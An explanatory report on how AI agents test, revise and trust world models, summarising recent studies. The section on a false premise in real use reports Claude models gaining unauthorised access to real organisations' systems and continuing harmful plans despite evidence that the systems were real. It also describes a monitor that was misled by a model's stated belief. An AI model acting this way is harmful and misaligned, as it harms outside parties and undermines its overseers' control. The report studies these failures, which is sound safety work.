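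Whether a test is worth running depends on the decisions it could change. Suppose that trusting the original model leads to a loss of 20 units if it is wrong, because the room is cold in the morning. Heating early wastes 4 units if the original model is right, and the test uses 1. If the original model and its rival are equally likely, the best choice without a test is to heat early, for an average loss of 2. Testing first reduces the average loss to just over 1, including the small chance of misreading the result. But if the rival has only a 2% chance of being right, trusting the original model loses 0.4 on average, and the test isn't worth running. Information gain leaves out these losses, so an agent that maximises only information gain can run tests whose results would not change its decisions.

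Averages are a poor guide when an outcome is irreversible. After ruining a store of medicine, an agent cannot use what it learned to save the medicine. There are several ways to limit the risk:

- **Limit the action.** Pagnier and colleagues capped the brightness of their light, because strong light can heat and damage a cell. A short test also limits harm, since the agent can read the thermometer before the next step.
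- **Require agreement that the test is safe.** The agent runs a test only if every candidate model predicts an acceptable outcome. For a medicine store that must stay between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, this excludes setting 5 on a mild day, because the original model predicts 21.5.
- **Set a budget for risk.** If each of ten experiments has at most a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance that any of them does is at most 1%.
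- **Test where failure is cheap.** The agent can try setting 5 while the store is empty, or on a copy of the equipment.

The second and third methods rely on the models under test, so a dangerous experiment can look safe if all of them leave out the same cause. A cut-out switch that turns the heater off at a fixed temperature does not depend on the models.

Avoiding the test is also risky. According to the original model, holding the room at 20 degrees when it is −5 outdoors requires setting 5. If the agent hasn't tried that setting before the first cold night, it will have to try it then, with the medicine inside. If the rival model is right, the room will fall to 19 degrees in one step.

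### How language models choose tests

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They had to find the rule by proposing other triples and being told whether each one fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Many people guessed a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two", and proposed triples like 8, 10, 12, which fit both their guess and the real rule. Only six people got the rule right on their first announcement. They had proposed 1.79 triples that did not fit their current guess for every one that did, compared with 0.24 for the others. Confirmation bias is the psychological term for the habit of looking for evidence that supports a guess.

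In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar task with 45 turns and a range of hidden rules. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and three sizes of Qwen3. They ran the Qwen3 models with and without a reasoning mode, for eleven configurations in total. Every configuration mostly chose tests that fitted its current guess, with between 0.14 and 0.72 tests against the guess for each one that fitted it.

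Two prompts borrowed from human studies helped models discover more rules. One told the model to build a triple opposite to its last one in some respect. The other asked it to find two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Averaged over both prompts, the six entries that used reasoning discovered 56% of the rules, up from 42%. With the opposites prompt alone, they discovered 55%, and the average for all eleven entries rose from 32% to 41%.

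Factors other than bias in choosing tests also affected success. Switching on reasoning greatly improved the Qwen3 models' success, although they then chose an even smaller share of tests against their guesses.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected in 1987 that a test meant to confirm a guess can also refute it. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "numbers that go up by two", the triple 1, 2, 3 fits the guess, but the answer "no" disproves it. Confirming tests fail to expose a wrong guess when the true rule is broader than the guess, as in Wason's experiment. Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's measure because their hidden rules were mostly broad. In general, an agent does better to ask whether a plausible rival model predicts a different result. Running the heater at setting 5 to confirm that it adds 2.5 degrees is a good test because the rival model predicts 1.5.

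### Resets, waiting and simulators

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 517 people with five language models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B) on AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. Players first explore a world without a goal. They then have to predict a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule changes, or reach a target arrangement.

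The human score was higher in every world and on every type of task. But that score reflects strong performance, because the researchers used the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem to reduce the effect of people who made little effort.

Resetting the world and waiting without acting each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but the two together made up less than 7% of any model's. Claude never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. A reset lets a player compare two actions from the same starting point, and waiting lets them compare acting with not acting. After resetting, people were also more likely than the models to repeat a similar sequence of moves. Warrier and colleagues suspect that this is how people tested their ideas, but they did not show that resets caused people's better scores.

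A simulator also lets an agent compare actions without the risk of taking them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the option of using a simulator: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. In games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were as accurate as possible. Average success still rose by only one or two percentage points for the GPT-5 models, and fell or stayed level for the rest. Forcing the agents to simulate before acting made their performance worse.

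For questions about pictures, the simulator was a video generator. Qian and colleagues interpret their cases as showing that agents mostly used it to check a single guess, and that it could produce a plausible scene that agreed with a wrong guess. They did not measure how often this happened. They recommend that an agent propose several explanations, simulate each, and keep the one that best matches what it has observed.

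### Newer models and the design of experiments

Newer models are better at discovering rules than the ones in those three studies. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which asks models to work out altered laws of physics, GPT-5.5 solved 21.7% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 26.4%.

AI agents are still weak at designing experiments. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a budget for observations and experiments, and had to find which of several variables directly affected an outcome. The variables had meaningless names, so the agents could not rely on prior knowledge.

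An experiment can mix direct and indirect effects. Suppose people open a window whenever the heater makes the room stuffy. Turning up the heater then warms the room less than it would with the window shut. To measure the heater's direct effect, the agent has to keep the window shut in every trial.

In worlds with linear laws, 94.4% of the errors that the researchers could trace arose before the agent had made any comparison that could isolate the effect. The counting method is biased toward this result because it assigns each error to the earliest step that failed. But in a separate test that supports the finding, one mid-range model found the right structure in 14 of 15 worlds when given data from properly controlled experiments, and in nine when given the same amount of data from experiments that did not hold the other variables fixed.

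A budget 125 times larger raised success in the linear worlds from 17% to 78%, mainly because the agents could try more variables. Even then, they ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of attempts. Three models that had never run controlled experiments unprompted did so with a five-step procedure, but they still did worse than stronger models.

Agents also misjudge how often to repeat a measurement. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated protein variants. On the main test, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements on variants they had already tried. GPT-6.1 Sol used 44% on repeats and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%. A simple fixed rule that used 24% on repeats led to a better final choice than any of the five models made.

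The three models that repeated most seemed to run out of new candidates to try. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repetition, but giving them a summary of their past readings barely changed it. An agent testing the two room models would make the same mistake if it kept repeating the trial at setting 2.

The strongest agents can also treat a result's agreement with their own reasoning as a test of that result. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a set of 56 research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate, succeeding in 46 of 168 attempts. Physicists who reviewed 168 attempts by leading agents found that the main weakness was a lack of rigorous thinking, such as checking a result with a circular argument. Gaps in the agents' knowledge of physics mattered less.

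## Revising the model after a failed test

After a failed test, an agent can usually change its model in several ways to fit the new observation. In the heated room example, it could raise the rate of heat loss, limit the heater's effect or add an unrecorded window, and any of these might remove the error. These changes differ in how much of the model they alter and how easily they can fit noise.

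### From shallow repairs to deep ones

The table lists five kinds of repair, starting with the one that changes least.

| Repair | Example in the heated room | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a parameter | Raise the loss rate from 0.1 to 0.12 | The refitted model predicts fresh readings, and estimates from different conditions agree |
| Switch to another model in a fixed library | Use a model that engineers prepared for the room with its vents open | That model predicts new readings to within the noise, and the current one does not |
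| Change the form of a law | Stop the heater's effect from growing above setting 4 | After refitting, the errors still depend on the heater setting |
| Add or remove a causal link | Let a ceiling fan, which is already in the records, affect the loss rate | The errors change when the agent switches the fan on and off and holds everything else fixed |
| Add a hidden variable | Add a window that is either open or shut | The same recorded situation and action lead to two distinct results, and recent errors help to predict the next one |

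Trying shallow repairs first makes sense because they need little data and keep the parts of the model that have passed earlier tests. But a shallow repair can hide a deep fault, as when refitting the machine with friction made it look less efficient. The agent should try a deeper repair when the shallow one lacks evidence, even if it has reduced the error.

Deeper repairs are more likely to overfit, or fit noise in the data, partly because there are so many to choose from. Ten variables, for example, have 90 possible causal links, counting each direction separately. If none of the links is real and the agent tests each at the 5% level, it will find four or five false links on average. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.45 standard deviations limits the chance of even one false link to about 5%, but the agent then needs about three times as much data to detect a real one.

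A hidden variable can fit noise even more easily. Suppose the room has no window and the model is correct, so its errors are pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. After each reading, the agent decides whether an imaginary window was open and moves its prediction 0.16 degrees towards the reading. This reduces the standard deviation of the errors to 0.12 degrees, although the agent has discovered nothing. The improvement disappears when the agent has to predict the next reading, because it can't know which way the noise will go.

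A real window that someone opens or shuts every 20 steps passes that test. The agent can infer the window's state from one reading after each change and then predict the next 19 readings to within the noise.

### Switching within a library

Engineers can sometimes anticipate the conditions a machine will meet and prepare a library of models, each with a controller that works well for it. A program called a supervisor then chooses which controller to use. In the classical version of this method, supervisory switching control, the supervisor runs every model in parallel and periodically switches to the controller whose model best fits the measurements. Engineers could prove that the machine would eventually become stable, but not how long the search would take.

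The search can be dangerous because the wrong controller may make the machine unstable, so that its movements keep growing. Sun and Jadbabaie (2026), in *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, prove a limit on the length of the search for a library of N models of the form

xₜ₊₁ = Aᵢxₜ + Bᵢuₜ + wₜ,  yₜ = Cᵢxₜ + ηₜ,

where x is the machine's hidden state, u the control input, y the measured output, and w and η are noise. Each model i has its own matrices A, B and C. The supervisor uses one controller for a fixed period and then tests the model that belongs to it.

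1. Estimate the starting state: use the first few outputs to work out the state in which the period began, assuming that the model is right. This separates the test from the effects of earlier controllers.
2. Check for instability: predict the last output of the period, and fail the model if the real output is too far away.
3. Check for a mismatch: throughout the period, the supervisor adds small random changes to the input. Subtract the response that the model predicts, and fail the model if the remainder still depends on those changes.

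The heated room shows why the random changes help. Suppose the model assumes that each unit on the heater adds 0.5 degrees, but the real figure is 0.3. If the agent varies the setting at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, each extra unit makes the room 0.2 degrees colder than predicted. After 36 steps, the average product of the change in setting and the prediction error is typically three standard deviations from zero. An outside disturbance such as a draught wouldn't produce this pattern, because it is unrelated to the agent's random changes.

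One period may not be enough to expose a wrong model. A controller that destabilises the machine fails the instability check with probability at least 2/5, and a wrong model with a stable controller fails the mismatch check with probability at least 1/2. The supervisor therefore tries controllers repeatedly, favouring those with high average scores and those it has used least. Sun and Jadbabaie prove that the supervisor finds the right controller with high probability after a number of steps that grows in proportion to N log² N.

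The theorem also bounds how far disturbances can push the machine, but the bound grows exponentially with N log N because several destabilising controllers could run in a row. Sun and Jadbabaie expect this worst case to be very rare and cite a proof that some such penalty is unavoidable.

Testing all the models on the same data shortens the search. *Finite-Time Analysis of Supervisory Switching Control via Graph-Structured Model Evaluation* (2026), by the same researchers, shows when data collected under one controller can test other controllers' models. If every controller's data can test every model, the number of periods needed grows only with log N.

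One simulation used a library of 21 models in which every controller except the right one made the system unstable. From the same difficult start, the output peaked at about 10,000 with a classical supervisor, 6,600 with an earlier method and 3,300 with the new one. A peak of 3,300 could still destroy a real machine, so a faster search alone does not make it safe to try out controllers.

Both theorems assume that the library contains the true model. The 21 models differ only in gain, and each gain is 1.2 times the one before. A real machine's gain would almost always fall between two of these values, and the theorems do not cover that case.

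Neither method can report that no model fits. In the 21-model example, if every model failed every test, their weights would fall equally. The supervisor would keep picking controllers at random and finally commit to the one it had picked most often. A classical supervisor can also settle on a wrong model if that model remains consistent with the data.

The agent could still detect the problem from its test results. In the newer method, engineers set a small upper limit in advance on the probability that the test rejects the true model, and this limit holds whatever happened in earlier periods. If the limit is 5%, the chance of rejecting the true model three times in a row is at most about 0.01%. An agent that sees every model fail three times in a row therefore has strong evidence that the true model is not among them. It can then switch to a fallback controller and look for a new model.

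### Editing a causal model

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, describe a system in which a language model builds new models by editing old ones. Each candidate is a structural causal model, which gives every variable an equation of the form

Vᵢ = fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ; Θᵢ),

where Paᵢ stands for the variables that directly affect Vᵢ, Uᵢ for hidden influences and Θᵢ for the parameters. A graph shows which variables affect which. The system works in rounds.

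1. Keep several rivals: store a group of candidate models, six in the main physics tests.
2. Interpret: for each candidate, infer which values of the hidden variables would best explain the evidence so far.
3. Choose an experiment: look for an intervention for which the candidates' predictions differ most.
4. Commit: record each candidate's prediction before running the experiment.
5. Compare: run the experiment and note where each prediction failed.
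6. Write correction rules: describe in plain words the pattern that a candidate misses, without deciding how to fix it. In the heated room, a rule might be "above setting 4, extra heating has no effect".
7. Edit: change a parameter, change the form of an equation, add or remove a link, or add or remove a hidden variable. Use the shallowest edits that satisfy the rules.
8. Recheck: compare the edited model's predictions with the results of all earlier experiments, and discard it if it contradicts them. Also discard it if it is inconsistent, for example because two variables each cause the other.

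Recording the predictions stops the language model from explaining away whatever result it gets. Rechecking against the old results rules out repairs that fit only the latest one, such as a lower heating rate that fits a trial at setting 5 but not the old readings at setting 2. But the old results also guided the repair, so passing the recheck is weaker evidence than predicting the next experiment correctly.

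A language model does all the reasoning, including judging which edit is shallowest. The preference for shallow edits is therefore an instruction that the model may follow badly.

### Two examples of revision

In one simulated world, particles attract each other by a force that the agent has to discover. By round 9 its model made the acceleration proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance. This predicted too strong a pull at medium distances. By round 30 the agent had replaced 1/r with

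S = K₁(r/λ) / (2πλ),

where K₁ is a standard mathematical function (a modified Bessel function) and λ is a length. At short distances, this formula is almost the same as 1/(2πr). At a distance of λ it gives 60% of that value, and at 3λ only 12%. Readings at short range alone could not have shown that the 1/r law was wrong.

The two remaining candidates agreed at long range, but at very short range one predicted 2.39 times the acceleration of the other. The result of an experiment at that range was 12.04 standard deviations from the first candidate's prediction and 4.12 from the second's. This clearly favoured the second candidate, in which the force levels off close to the particle, but did not show that its numbers were right. By round 59 the agent had replaced the distance r with √(r² + ε²), where ε is a small length, and kept the rest of the model.

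In the other example, early evidence pointed to the wrong structure. The agent had to find out how three genes affect each other. After four observations, a model in which gene B activates gene C fitted slightly better than one in which B suppresses C. The agent then chose experiments for which the two models disagreed strongly. In one, the measured output was 115, while the activation model predicted 25 and the suppression model predicted 78. After 16 observations, the agent switched to the suppression model. Both structures were on the list of permitted answers, so the example shows the agent choosing well between known possibilities rather than inventing a new one.

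### Results on DiscoverPhysics

DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark with altered physical laws, scores an agent's written explanation as well as its predictions. The table compares the benchmark's standard agent with and without EvoSCM.

| Measure | GPT-5.5, standard | GPT-5.5, EvoSCM | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, EvoSCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 51.64% | 75.09% | 63.64% | 79.13% |
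| Success at the first attempt | 7.27% | 56.36% | 34.76% | 43.82% |
| Success within five attempts | 27.27% | 63.64% | 63.64% | 72.73% |
| Experiments used | 2,206 | 1,685 | 5,296 | 3,543 |

With GPT-5.5, EvoSCM also reduced the prediction error about a hundredfold. The standard agent's first-attempt success was unusually low in this comparison, but EvoSCM's 56.36% is still far above the 21.7% in the benchmark's own report. With GPT-5.6 Sol, first-attempt success rose by only 9 percentage points, compared with 49 for GPT-5.5, so stronger language models may benefit less from this kind of help.

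Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. The table gives the explanation scores with GPT-5.5.

| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 75.09% |
| Free rewriting instead of the four kinds of edit | 70.73% |
| No inference of hidden variables | 69.58% |
| No recheck against earlier evidence | 67.09% |
| No correction rules | 66.37% |
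| No predictions recorded beforehand | 63.47% |
| One candidate instead of six | 63.27% |
| Hypotheses in ordinary prose instead of causal models | 48.18% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.45% |

The fixed menu of edits contributed least. Keeping rival models and recording predictions contributed more, and the largest losses came from dropping the causal models or choosing experiments at random. An agent that revises its model carefully therefore still needs to choose informative experiments.

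Revising a model is easier in these worlds than it would be in a laboratory or a factory. Their measurements are noisy, but simulated experiments harm nobody, and the benchmark's designers know the true law and can score the answer. Zhao and colleagues name costly interventions, noisy observations and the lack of a known answer as problems for future work.

Faulty instruments are another problem, because all four kinds of edit change the model and none corrects or removes bad data. If a thermometer gave one badly wrong reading, the agent could discard the correct model during the recheck because it contradicts that reading. In a real system, an agent would also need a way to repeat a suspicious measurement or set it aside.

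### When a refutation changes nothing

An agent can run good tests and still not revise its model. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 runs by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. The tasks ranged from routine simulations to identifying unknown substances. To analyse the agents' reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label steps in the run records as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments.

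In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. The rate was lower on tasks that required agents to test hypotheses, but it was still 60%. The agent never updated a belief in 71% of the records, and only 26% contained a revision prompted by a refutation. An agent whose first idea is right has nothing to revise, so the 26% is not the share of refutations that agents acted on.

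Ríos-García and colleagues also compared two scaffolds, the programs that prompt a language model and pass it the results of its actions. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, while the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the failures. But both scaffolds were general-purpose and kept no separate record of hypotheses. EvoSCM is a scaffold designed for revision, and its results with GPT-5.5 suggest that such a scaffold can help a great deal.

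A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) did this with questions about biological data. Shuffling the data without changing their meaning almost never altered the agents' answers. When the researchers reversed the evidence behind the correct answer, 61% of runs followed the new evidence and 30% kept the old answer. When they removed the evidence, agents often reported that the data did not support an answer and then gave the old one anyway. The agents may have been relying on what they already knew. That is sensible in ordinary work but dangerous when the system they are studying has changed.

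*Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 submissions from nine agents on longer research projects and found the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. Some agents accepted results despite contradictory evidence, and others listed their method's shortcomings in the final report instead of trying another method.

Failure to revise is only one way agents go wrong. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) classified the failures of an agent using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on two benchmarks. In about a quarter of the failures, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. The most common failure on one benchmark was making claims that the agent's own data did not support, and on the other it was searching too narrowly for hypotheses.

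### Keeping a record of beliefs

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) tried to make revision explicit in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol records each hypothesis in a permanent log, along with the probability the agent assigns to it. The agent can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. In one run, a hypothesis fell from 0.35 to 0.16, so the agent marked it as refuted.

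The researchers compared this agent with an ordinary planning agent on a question about crystal structures. Both used GPT-5.5, and each ran three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent using the protocol usually recorded an update after it recorded evidence. This comparison covers only what the agents wrote down, and the planning agent had no log for beliefs. It may have updated its beliefs without recording it, in which case nobody could check which result caused the change.

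Under this protocol, every hypothesis that the agent gave a starting probability above 0.7 ended up supported, across three research questions. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested them severely enough. Giving the agent a plausible but false hypothesis with a high starting probability, along with tests that can refute it, could show which explanation is right.

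### A false premise in real use

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Each model's picture of what its actions would do included the premise that its surroundings were simulated and, if that were true, an attack would harm nobody.

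During the incident, Claude Mythos 5 received plenty of evidence that it was not in a simulation, but it usually described what it saw as part of one. It clearly identified the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. The gap was smaller for an internal research model. While trying to work out whether its surroundings were real, it counted 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real environment, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

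The research model did run tests, but concluded that it was inside a complete copy of the internet. Like the imaginary window, this premise can be adjusted to fit any observation. Suppose an agent starts out 94% sure it is in an ordinary closed test network, and gives a 1% chance to a complete copy of the internet and 5% to the real one. If it then sees things that an ordinary test network could not produce, only the last two possibilities remain. The real internet is still five times as likely as the copy, so its probability rises to about 83%. The agent makes a mistake if it transfers its confidence in the ordinary test network to the far less plausible copy.

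Revising the stated belief was not enough to change what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic reran part of the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan. Adding evidence that the surroundings were real raised the share of runs in which the model said they were real, or at least considered it, from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead with the plan in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet made it give up that route every time, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

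Pressure to finish the task may explain some of this. When Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to let it end a broken exercise without penalty, the model always ended the exercise within four turns of finding that its original target had disappeared. It had no such option in the real incident, where it eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

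Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue. An agent therefore has to check its assumptions about what it is allowed to do as well as about its environment.

Anthropic also revised its own explanation, having reported in July that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After the reruns and other tests, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. One of its newer monitoring programs made a similar mistake when it accepted from Mythos 5's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated, and did not flag the incident.

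In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. The result therefore doesn't show how often they would keep to that premise if it were false.

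## Relying on the model only as far as it has been tested

A model that has passed its tests is still wrong somewhere, so an agent has to decide which of its predictions to act on. Average accuracy isn't enough to decide this, because errors matter only when they change the choice of action. Suppose heater A lights on 50% of attempts and heater B on 49.5%, but the model predicts 50% for A and 50.5% for B. The model is off by only one percentage point, yet a planner that follows it picks the worse heater. If the model instead always gets the colour of the heater's indicator lamp wrong, every state it predicts is false, but the agent's plans for warming the room are no worse.

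*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves both points in general. An arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can reverse the ranking of two actions, and a model whose predicted states never match the real ones can still give every policy its correct value. An agent therefore has to judge a model one decision at a time. The model above is good enough to compare heater A with one that lights 75% of the time, but not to compare A with B. Choosing the slightly worse heater once does little harm, but small errors can add up over a long plan.

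### Telling a bad forecast from a bad decision rule

When an agent that uses a model does badly, the fault may lie in the model or in the rule that turned its predictions into a choice. Zhu and colleagues split the total loss into two parts:

loss = [J* − J(π°)] + [J(π°) − J(π̂)].

Here J is the true average return of a policy, J* is the best achievable return, π̂ is the policy the decision rule produced with the agent's model, and π° is the policy the same rule would have produced with a perfect model. The first bracket is the loss due to the decision rule, and the second is the loss due to the model. The second can be negative, since a wrong model sometimes leads a poor rule to a good action by luck.

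Passive experience cannot show whether a failure comes from the agent's model or its decision rule. Suppose a room has three heaters. A is broken, C works, and nobody has tried B. The agent's model predicts that none of them works. Its decision rule compares only A and B and picks A if they tie, so the agent switches on A every night and the room stays cold. If B works, the fault is in the model, because a correct prediction would have led the rule to pick B. If B is also broken, the fault is in the rule, because it never considers C. The agent's record is the same in both cases, since it only ever sees A produce no heat, as the model predicted.

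More nights of the same record do not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that in such cases any estimate of the rule's share of the loss can be wrong by at least half the total loss, no better than always guessing half. Trying B would settle the question. In 400 simulated pairs of worlds that differed only in an action the agent had not tried, targeted trials raised the accuracy of the diagnosis from 50.25%, about chance, to 100%.

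### A gate for each decision

Dual-Frontier avoids having to assign blame by asking a narrower question before each use of the model: is there enough evidence that the proposed action beats a stated reference, such as what the agent would do without the model? The agent acts on the model only if

T = S − B − ξ > 0,

where S is the advantage the model predicts, B is a bound on how far errors in the model could distort that advantage, and ξ is a margin for estimation error, which arises because the agent can simulate only a limited number of runs.

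Suppose the predicted advantage is 0.30, the model-error bound is 0.20 and the estimation error is 0.05. Subtracting both errors from the advantage gives T = 0.05, so the agent acts. If the bound is 0.28 instead, T is −0.03. The real advantage could then be negative, so the agent keeps to the reference and gathers evidence about the parts of the model this comparison depends on. If the predicted advantage is only 0.04, it is smaller than the estimation error, and the agent sets the proposal aside. More simulated runs might then reveal an advantage without any real trials. Failing the gate does not show that the action is harmful or that the model is wrong.

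At every step, an agent can follow the model if the gate allows it and the reference otherwise. If the bounds hold in every state the agent could reach, its average return is at least as high as under the reference alone, though single runs can still turn out worse.

The bounds widen quickly as plans get longer. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most ε. Over H steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most H(H − 1)ε. If ε is 0.01, this bound is 0.9 for a 10-step plan and 3.8 for a 20-step plan, or 9% and 19% of the highest possible return.

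Small advantages also take many real observations to confirm. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so halving the advantage takes four times as many, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate. However, reusing observations greatly reduces the number needed. In one small simulated world, a single set of 664 observations was enough for 200 different comparisons, while collecting new observations for each comparison took 350,400.

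### Where the error bound comes from

In practice nobody knows the largest error a model could make. Dual-Frontier estimates a bound from past decisions with a method called conformal calibration:

1. Collect n past decisions for which the real advantage is known, and calculate each error e, the absolute difference between the predicted and real advantage.
2. Give each decision a rough score u for how large an error to expect, based for example on how much repeated predictions disagreed. Calculate q = e − u.
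3. Sort the values of q from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate the user accepts.
4. For a new decision, set B to its score u plus that value, or to zero if the sum is negative.

With 99 past decisions and α at 10%, k is 90. The new decision's q is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places among the sorted values, so it has a 10% chance of landing above the 90th. This argument holds even if the world model has the wrong structure. With α at 5%, the method needs at least 19 past decisions to give a finite bound.

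The argument assumes that the old and new decisions are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. This assumption can hold even if the model leaves out a window, provided people open the window as often after the calibration as during it, because the recorded errors already include its effect. Calibrating in autumn and then relying on the bound during the first hard frost breaks the assumption, as does retraining the model or switching to a planner that proposes bolder actions.

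Even when the assumption holds, the failure rate applies to all decisions, not just those that pass the gate. Suppose the combined allowance for model error and estimation error is 10%, and the gate passes 20% of proposals. In the worst case, half of the actions that pass are no better than the reference. The worst case matters because a proposal is more likely to pass if the model overrates it.

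Calibration also requires knowing what the proposed action and the reference action would each have achieved. A benchmark that supplies the right answers makes this easy to find out, but it is much harder when trying one of the actions might ruin a store of medicine.

### The gate on tool-use tasks

Zhu and colleagues tested the gate on three benchmarks that require a language model to write correct calls to software tools. Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B wrote a first answer, then a second model, Qwen-AgentWorld, which predicts the consequences of actions, proposed a revision. The researchers compared different rules for accepting or rejecting the same revisions, using 20% of the tasks for calibration and the rest for testing. The table gives average task success in per cent.

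| When to accept the revision | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 63.46 | 73.95 |
| Always | 50.81 | 50.66 |
| When the world model is confident | 68.70 | 72.51 |
| When the predicted risk is low | 75.60 | 76.57 |
| When repeated predictions agree | 80.05 | 80.96 |
| When the Dual-Frontier gate is positive | 91.62 | 92.03 |

For Llama, always trusting the world model was worse than not using it. The drop came from one benchmark, BFCL v4, where success fell from 69.12% to 22.50%. Success rose slightly on the other two. The gate accepted 57.59% of the revisions.

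Much of the improvement came from comparing the predicted consequences of the two answers. Accepting every revision with a positive predicted advantage, without either error term, already gave Llama 84.57%. Adding only the margin for estimation error raised this to 87.31%, and adding only the model-error bound raised it to 90.61%.

The calibration and test tasks came from the same benchmarks, which makes exchangeability far more plausible than for an agent working in a changing environment. In a separate test on small simulated worlds, the gate reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% of requests. But the strictest version of the bound, which holds for all decisions at once, could reject every proposal when data were scarce.

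### Guarding against every plausible model

An agent can also do without a single trusted model. It keeps a set C of models that the evidence has not ruled out, and picks the action with the best worst case:

a* = argmax_a min_{m ∈ C} V_m(a),

where V_m(a) is the value of action a if model m is true. In the earlier choice between trusting the original room model, which risks a loss of 20 units, and heating early, which risks 4, worst-case planning heats early however unlikely the rival model is. If the rival has only a 2% chance of being right, this loses 3.92 units on average, compared with 0.4 for trusting the original.

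The result depends heavily on which models count as plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If nobody knows who is right, the only safe estimate of the chance of harm is the highest that any member gives. Some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the method ranks them by probability and keeps a theory only if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

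Suppose four theories predict the effect of a proposed action as follows.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.5% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average chance of harm is 3.6%, so an agent with a limit of 5% would go ahead. With α at 0.05, the cautious method keeps A, B and C and uses their highest estimate, 20%, so it blocks the action.

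If α is smaller than δ times the probability that the agent initially gave to the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the real chance of harm never exceeds the bound. By the same kind of betting argument as Ville's inequality, the true theory's probability has at most a chance δ of ever falling below that product, and the theory stays in the set as long as its probability doesn't fall that far. However, the agent doesn't know which theory is true, so it cannot be sure how small α has to be. If the true theory started at 10% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.005. Theory D then joins the set and the bound rises to 90%.

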